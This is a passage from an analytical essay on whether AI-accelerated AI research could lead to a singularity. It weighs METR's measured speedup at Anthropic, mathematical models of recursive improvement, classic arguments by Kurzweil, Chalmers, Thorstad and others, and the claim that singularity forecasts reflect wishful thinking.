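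| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks they matter a lot. They make it hard to maintain that progress was unchanged apart from one jump at Mythos Preview, which a sceptic could conclude from the public models alone.

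Adding unreleased models only at the end of a chart can also make the trend look too steep, because they appear before they would have reached the public. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had test scores for every model Anthropic had built, which should reduce this problem.

METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also thought Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, and the speedup ratio depends heavily on that baseline. If Anthropic's normal rate were 30% higher than the one METR measured, a speedup of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5.

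According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure may also be too high because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. But the index may miss real progress too. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress, although Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for its own staff. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal research and did not try to give it broad skills.

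Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take much of this on trust.

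### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The timing gives some support to that guess. Rodriguez notes that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but would not explain why it lasted. But METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI as the main cause. Since Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind the 80%, the figure is best read as the opinion of people who had seen unusually good data.

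Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

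People's estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises METR's 2025 experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, but the error in people's judgement may well have persisted. When METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work, their estimates averaged about 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

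METR had also criticised an earlier staff survey by Anthropic. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the conclusions Anthropic drew from the answers.

Counts of code avoid relying on self-reports, but they do not measure the code's quality or concision. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Outside estimates from earlier in the year were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in research engineering at Anthropic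 and OpenAI at about 1.6 times.

These estimates measure different things, so they can differ without contradicting one another. Faster coding does not shorten the experiments, and extra research may add less than it used to if ideas are getting harder to find, as happened with computer chips.

### Anthropic's own verdict

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out how Anthropic's safety policy defines its threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

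In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR disagreed with how the company had presented this. It calculated that figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed that threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

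In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. METR reported 1.9 in November, but much of the difference comes from newer models and from the label. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both Anthropic's figure and two, so the measurements cannot establish whether the company's speedup was above or below two.

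On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a finished model and the second concerns a forecast.

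Zinner sees good reason to allow forecasts, since the research that speeds up progress is already over by the time benchmark scores show the change, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the filing gives no date or size for the acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public report. Outsiders can compare the November decision with test scores only after those models exist.

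## Whether acceleration leads to a singularity

AI progress can speed up without leading to a singularity. A company that finds a better way to train its models may improve them twice as fast from then on and never speed up again. A singularity can also occur without any earlier acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose people have doubled the speed of computers every two years for decades, which is a steady rate of growth, and AI then takes over the research and works at the speed of the newest chips. The first doubling under AI takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite.

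A singularity depends on whether each improvement shortens the wait for the next one, and on how long that continues. Nordmann could therefore be right about the past and still be wrong about the singularity, and the speedup in AI that Epoch and METR measured could be real without leading to one.

### A model with one number

Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before it. The table gives the total time in months.

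| k | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 26 | 33 | 39 | just under 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 49 | 78 | 105 | 120 |
| 1 | 36 | 60 | 120 | 240 | never |
| 1.2 | 44 | 89 | 312 | 2,240 | never |

In a simple model, capability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is below one, infinitely many doublings take a total of 12/(1 − k) months, which is 40 months when k = 0.7. If k is one, growth is exponential. If k is 1.2, capability still grows forever, but the first twenty doublings take 187 years.

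The value of k depends on the balance between two effects: ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last, but better AI can do more research. According to the discussion *the ai explosion might never happen*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes this balance with a number r. Each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the software gets better by r doublings. Suppose r is 2, the amount of computing hardware is fixed, and AI does all the research. Each doubling of software then takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast, so k is 1.41/2, or about 0.7. If r is 0.8, k is about 1.2. Davidson's threshold for a runaway is r = 1, where k is also 1.

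The value of k could change. If it were 0.7 for the first three doublings and 1.2 afterwards, the doublings would take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 7.1, 8.5 and 10.2 months. Someone who measured progress for the first 26 months would find strong acceleration and might well expect a singularity 14 months later.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review in 2011 that k would change in the wrong direction for a singularity. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the argument in steps, condensed here to five.

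1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, so a trend in chips can't deliver it alone.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. They are unlikely to understand the brain by 2045. Neuroscience advances irregularly and shows no sign of exponential acceleration. It also meets a "complexity brake", because the more researchers learn about one level of the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.
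4. They are unlikely to copy a brain by then, because even a perfect scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave.
5. They are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch, because AI research is far from that goal, doesn't improve exponentially, and meets the same brake.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine about a week later. He said software had improved as dramatically as hardware, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, only part of which concerns the brain, so the brain's trillions of connections must come from repeating a much smaller design.

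Allen and Greaves were right that the science of the brain would advance slowly. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and nobody has a detailed account of how it thinks. But AI companies have built systems that write software and prove theorems without such an account, taking little from neuroscience beyond the idea of a network of simple units with adjustable connections. Allen and Greaves had listed this approach and dismissed it. They could still be right to doubt that human-level AI will arrive by 2045, but for reasons other than the slow progress of brain science.

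The brake has held up better than their conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Meanwhile, leading AI companies increased their staff two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. This resembles the history of computer chips, where each advance took more effort than the last and companies paid for it.

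Kurzweil's argument from the genome also has a gap, because it limits only the length of the brain's design, and a short design can still be very hard to find. He was closer to right in expecting that a compact design could produce a complicated mind. The program that trains a language model is short compared with the network it produces, and most of the network's complexity comes from the training data.

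### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's idea a more careful form in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this in turn will lead to AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters" to allow for disasters or a decision to stop. He was much less specific than Kurzweil about dates, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

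The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 73 generations multiply intelligence by a thousand. If the generations all take the same time, this is ordinary exponential growth, with k equal to one. So his conclusion doesn't require acceleration in the strict sense, only that the percentage gains don't shrink.

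But the argument would fail even if the gains shrank slowly. If each generation's gain is a tenth smaller than the last (10%, then 9%, then 8.1% and so on), intelligence never gets past 2.7 times its starting level.

Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He wrote that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer "and nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), also a philosopher, argues that this is far too little evidence, because one moment from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the thesis holds over a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he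 did.

Chalmers answers the complaint about confusion by noting in his paper that the argument works equally well with another capacity in place of "intelligence", such as skill at designing AI. His lack of evidence is a more serious problem. In 2010 he had no example of AI helping to design AI, so he had to argue from Turing. Researchers can now try to measure how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, which is the evidence he needed.

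### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. Because such sustained growth is so unusual, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts it. That was a fair starting point, but fast growth in AI's measured abilities looks less unusual now than when he wrote. METR's time horizons, for example, doubled about eight times in three years. However, time horizons are not the same as intelligence, and Chalmers's argument depends on growth continuing far beyond the human level.

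His most important objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, and points out that this is a fact about the pond, so replacing human anglers with AI does not change it. The best reply grants all of this and asks how much harder the ideas get. On the figures from Bloom and his colleagues, each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the amount of research that computers did, the next one would have taken 1.14/2, or 57%, of the time. Harder ideas alone don't prevent a runaway. They do so only when the difficulty grows faster than the research effort. (The calculation leaves out factories and experiments, which computers would not have sped up so easily.)

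He also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to limit the overall speedup, because however much nine-tenths of a process speeds up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. This is a good argument against an infinite rate of progress, but a weak one against a dramatic rate. Ord observes that a tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerous even if the speedup never increases.

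Thorstad concludes from the physical limits on chips, such as the size of atoms, that growth will slow, and at some point it surely must. But he would need to show that the limits lie close to human ability, and he cannot infer that about software from a slowdown in chips. Ord lists several ceilings that might stop an explosion early, such as the maximum performance of silicon chips or a lack of training data on things people seldom write down, but nobody knows how high these ceilings are.

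Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

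Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither description is more correct. The objection therefore doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible, but it does show that anyone who says intelligence has doubled needs to explain what has doubled.

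### Thinking, testing and hard problems

Kevin Kelly called the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself "thinkism". In a 2008 essay he argued that no AI could cure cancer or ageing just by thinking about them, because somebody has to run experiments, and cells grow and people age at their own speed. He also argued that an AI could not read every past experiment in nuclear physics and have a fusion reactor working the next day.

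Kelly's objection holds for most of the natural sciences, but it is weaker for research on AI itself. AI experiments usually involve training a model or changing how one runs, and they finish sooner on faster chips. Better methods can also shorten the training time for a model of the same size. But the experiments still use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of models, and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a product. If AI systems think of good experiments much faster than companies can add chips, the experiments will have to wait for computing power.

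A different argument is that many problems are too hard for any intelligence to do much better than people. For example, the number of possible routes through a set of cities grows so fast with the number of cities that no known method is guaranteed to find the shortest one quickly in every case. The writer Gwern Branwen answered this in his essay "Complexity no Bar to AI". He argued that theories of computational difficulty mostly concern perfect solutions to the worst cases, whereas a route within a few per cent of the shortest is good enough for almost any purpose. He added that an AI could avoid a hard problem or replace it with an easier one. In his view, an AI only has to do better than people, who face the same mathematical limits and think more slowly, and a small advantage in a contest can be enough to win everything.

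This is a convincing case that hard problems don't keep AI near the human level, but it does not show that each improvement speeds up the next. An AI could outperform every person at chess, trading and programming even if each further advance took longer than the last.

### How short a generation can get

The model with k has no minimum doubling time. With k = 0.7, the twentieth doubling takes about ten hours, and nobody could train, test and deploy a new leading model in that time. To examine the consequences, Ord distinguishes the doubling time of capability from the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build.

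If each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, the doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days by the fourth generation and keeps halving with each one after that. Capability rises 32,768-fold in the first year, but it is still finite at every later date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

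Ord proves that a model of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite,

where Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the capability it adds. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the improvements. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n. Almost everything depends on how fast the loop shrinks.

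The time each generation takes probably can't shrink to nothing. According to Ord, an AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system. Suppose k is 0.7, each generation brings one doubling, and no generation can take less than a month. The first seven doublings take about 37 months. After that, capability doubles every month, so it grows about 4,000-fold a year but doesn't reach a singularity.

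Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through stages like these: steady growth at human speed, acceleration as AI takes over the research, steady growth at machine speed, and a levelling off. His proof matters most to people who expect literal infinity, and he says he isn't sure that anyone in the field does. It matters less to everyone else, because growth of 4,000-fold a year would be a singularity in Vinge's sense even if it never reached infinity.

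Ord's analysis also implies that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out a singularity unless people already know the form of the curve, because slow growth can speed up later and fast growth can slow down. This supports Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers's single example, but it also means that slow progress in one period is poor evidence that an explosion can't happen. Ord suggests that regulators could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

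### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, tried to estimate whether today's loop can sustain acceleration by itself. They describe it with elasticities, where the elasticity of one thing to another is the percentage change in the first when the second rises by 1%. In their basic model, AI algorithms become more efficient, this makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. With staff and computing power held fixed, progress speeds up by itself if

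a + bc > 1.

Here a is the elasticity of the rate of improvement to the efficiency already reached, b is its elasticity to AI capability, and c is the elasticity of capability to efficiency. If a + bc equals one, growth is exponential, and if it is lower, the growth rate falls over time. Studies of other industries estimate that a is well below one, because ideas get harder to find, so the feedback through AI, bc, has to be large enough to bring the sum up to one.

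They then measured capability on Epoch's index. The condition holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so at 9% a point, productivity would grow 3.3-fold in a year, compared with the sevenfold growth the condition requires.

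By that estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. At full strength, the loop would also double the rate of research with each doubling of efficiency, so k would be 1. At 60%, it multiplies the rate by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so each doubling takes 2/1.5 times as long as the one before, and k is about 1.3. This assumes that all growth in research comes from AI. Companies are also adding people and chips, so progress can accelerate even though the loop couldn't sustain that acceleration alone.

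Ramez Naam, whose chart of Mythos Preview made its jump look ordinary, is more sceptical. He estimates the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to set off an explosion. If his scale is comparable, the loop has only 10 to 20% of the strength it needs, and k is between 1.7 and 1.9. He and the economists agree that the loop is too weak now but disagree a lot about how soon that could change. If its strength doubled every year, it would cross the economists' threshold in about eight months and Naam's in two to three years.

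Neither figure deserves much weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort grew as fast as the stock of AI chips, each doubling of effort brought between 0.9 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. This ratio is Davidson's r, and the range extends from below his threshold to well above it. METR (2026) reported in a July note that two of the economists considered their calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

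They also describe how a strong loop could weaken if AI improves some parts of the work much more than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI can improve that code by at most a factor of two. Progress would speed up for a while, until the parts that had improved less became bottlenecks. The loop also needs AI to be good only at improving AI, so it could run for some time while abilities that matter more to the economy, but are harder to check, improve at the old pace.

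Other feedback loops might take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with AI that improves its own software, but AI could also speed up other parts of its development, including the design and manufacture of chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a financial loop. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled employee, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for many more chips. This loop doesn't need brilliant new ideas, but each cycle takes far longer than in the software loop because factories take years to build.

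On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in a paper that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). This does not contradict the economists' result of two weeks earlier, because their calibration concerns AI that mostly assists people, while the warning concerns AI that replaces them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes such a system as one that handles the whole research cycle, from choosing the questions to testing the new model. As long as people do an essential part of the work, their number limits the pace. Once they don't, k could fall below one even if it had been above one at every earlier stage. The authors' eminence is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but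 it isn't evidence for any particular value of k.

### Whether METR's study changes the estimates

METR found in November, after all of these estimates were made, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

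The model shows how naive such an extrapolation can be. At 1.9 times the old pace, the average since October 2025, progress that used to take 12 months takes 6.3. If every later step shortened by the same ratio, infinitely many more steps would fit into the following seven months. But a single jump to a faster pace, after which every step takes 6.3 months, would produce the same two figures. An average for the whole period can't distinguish between these two cases.

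The study does make a growing loop more likely, because METR found that AI's contribution to the speedup was increasing over time, according to The Indian Express. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, relayed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. So people remain essential to the loop, and the situation that the September paper warned about has not occurred.

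METR's staff polls are very weak evidence, and the economists' 9% figure has much the same weakness because it also rests on engineers' reports. In the economists' formula, the doubling in self-reported productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model would come to about 15% per index point, almost exactly the threshold, if the newer model scored five points higher.

The doubled pace can't replace those reports, because it measures the loop's result, not its strength. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI may have had to supply far more than twice the research to double the pace. Outsiders would need to know how quickly the research was getting harder and what the bottlenecks were to work out how much more, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

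## The charge of wishful thinking

Zorpette's version of this charge, unlike Nordmann's, was about motives. He claimed that people predict an early singularity because they don't want to die. Wishful thinking in this sense means believing something because one wants it to be true, whatever the evidence for it.

The charge of wishful thinking is a claim about psychology, and proving that hope shaped a forecast would not show that the forecast is wrong. A hopeful forecast can still be correct, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket out of blind hope occasionally wins.

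### Kurzweil's father

Most of the evidence about Kurzweil comes from his own statements, which the science writer Adam Becker collects in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Kurzweil's father, a conductor and music teacher, died of a heart attack in 1970 at the age of 57, when his son was 22. Kurzweil says this death first led him to explore what future technology might do. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots will read from living people's brains, including his own. The resulting program could converse as his father did. Kurzweil even argues that it could resemble his father more closely than the man himself would if he were still alive.

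Ray Kurzweil hopes to avoid dying. In 2024 he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that by 2029 a diligent person would gain a year of life expectancy for every year that passed, and that the gain would exceed a year after that. If he dies before then, he plans to leave instructions for future machines to scan his frozen body. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, but he turned 76 that year without any such treatment.

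The dates fit the motive quite well. In 2005, when Kurzweil published his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, an average American man his age could expect to live until about 2028. But he derived the forecast from trends in hardware and brain research, which readers can check without knowing anything about his father.

### The rapture of the nerds

The best-known version of the religious comparison comes from *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod. A character in it calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In his account, they feel trapped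 in a flawed world, expect a perfect one soon, and hope to enter it in new and better bodies, which people would get by copying their minds into machines.

Some believers had noticed the likeness to religion. Becker quotes Vinge's afterword to a 1986 novel, which called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for a singularity was appearing amid religious excitement about the year 2000. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, which hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, said in 1994 that the need for transcendence was "deeply built into humanity". He thought people could now see that the technology for it was coming.

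Becker also argues that the real appeal of the singularity is political, the promise that benevolent machines will turn disputes over politics and economics into programming problems. He finds the same promise in a 1950 story by Isaac Asimov, in which infallible machines run the world economy and quietly sideline people who resist them.

Geraci's account helps explain why the idea attracted people who had no interest in churches, but it is weak evidence that the idea is false. A forecast of sudden improvement will resemble salvation, and a forecast of disaster will resemble the Last Judgement, whether or not the forecaster is right. The comparison also overlooks that researchers can at least try to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, while nobody can measure how close the Rapture is.

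### The Maes-Garreau law

A more specific version of the charge is that people predict the singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) traces this idea to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, she had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn 70, and the two matched in every case.

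Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data, so Kelly and a researcher gathered newer predictions of the singularity. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. Kelly nevertheless proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau: most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them.

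Kelly's own data barely support this, since half is not most and few people live to 100. The law is also much weaker than what Maes reported, because a date can fall within someone's lifetime without falling near the end of it. Any forecast of less than 40 years by a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 fits Kelly's law. Kelly also offered an innocent explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths and so predict things they can picture. This would lead even people with no hope of living forever to predict early dates.

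Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger claim. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both organisations took the singularity seriously, so the two men were hardly neutral, but they published their data. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong assigned each of the 95 a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

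Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's lifespan could be estimated, 12 (22%) put human-level AI within five years either side of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall in any ten-year window, so there is little sign that they cluster around the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another check, on a later version of the same data. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 70-year-old perhaps 15, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

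These results are strong evidence against the law for predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which Maes had collected, because uploading could save a person from death directly. It also suggests a broader test of wishful thinking, which is to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner than those who don't.

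### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find that predicted dates clustered around a fixed number of years after the forecast. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed much the same pattern.

A forecast of about 20 years makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but probably won't be proved wrong while they hold their current job. That would be a more modest kind of wishful thinking, about their career. Some people may also say "20 years" because they have no idea.

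The study's most widely repeated finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. The error does not affect the test of age or the cluster in the data as a whole.

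Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table gives the results for an edited version of the data.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who had made human-level AI their career were the most optimistic, as one would expect if wishful thinking shaped their predictions. But people who already expect it soon have more reason to choose that career, and each group was very small.

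Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the mistaken finding that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" and advises caution about forecasts. The advice is sensible anyway, because the predicted dates in the original study often differed by 50 years.

### People who fear the singularity

Many people who expect a singularity dread it. Vinge's 1993 paper listed human extinction among the possible results, and Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that AI will probably kill everyone.

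Good is an especially useful case because he changed his mind about whether an ultraintelligent machine would be welcome. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building one early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He still expected such a machine, whereas one would expect a belief based on hope to weaken once he lost that hope.

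A critic can answer that fear has its own rewards, such as the feeling of living at the most important time in history. That may be true of some people. But if both hope and fear count as signs of wishful thinking, the charge applies to almost everyone with an opinion about the singularity. A sceptical writer or programmer may be wishful too, finding it comforting to think that no machine will do the job as well as they do.

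A motive also does not refute an argument. Kurzweil's equations have the same solutions whoever solves them. Motives matter more when a case depends on judgement, such as deciding which events count as milestones or whether a prediction has come true. Armstrong and Sotala point out that judgement is likely to be poor in AI forecasting even without bias, because experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to learn the answer. The accuracy of a forecaster's shorter-term predictions is therefore a fairer test than the forecaster's hopes.

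### Kurzweil marks his own work

Critics can check many of Kurzweil's predictions. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In early 2010 he wrote that, of his 108 predictions for 2009, 89 were "entirely correct" and another 13 were "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. In a longer count he gave himself 127 out of 147, or 86%.

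John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, disputed these marks in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. In 1990, for instance, Kurzweil predicted that people would use computers to reach networks of libraries and information services. But the French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals for similar purposes in 1981, and almost three million were in use by 1987.

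Rennie's other complaint was that many of the predictions had too many loopholes to fail. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. He may have meant that people would use smartphones and other small devices instead, but those were already on sale when he spoke. He had also predicted that displays built into glasses would project images into users' eyes by 2009. He defended this by saying that some such systems existed and that he had never claimed they would be common. The defence fits his wording, but it makes the prediction nearly worthless, since a single working system would fulfil it.

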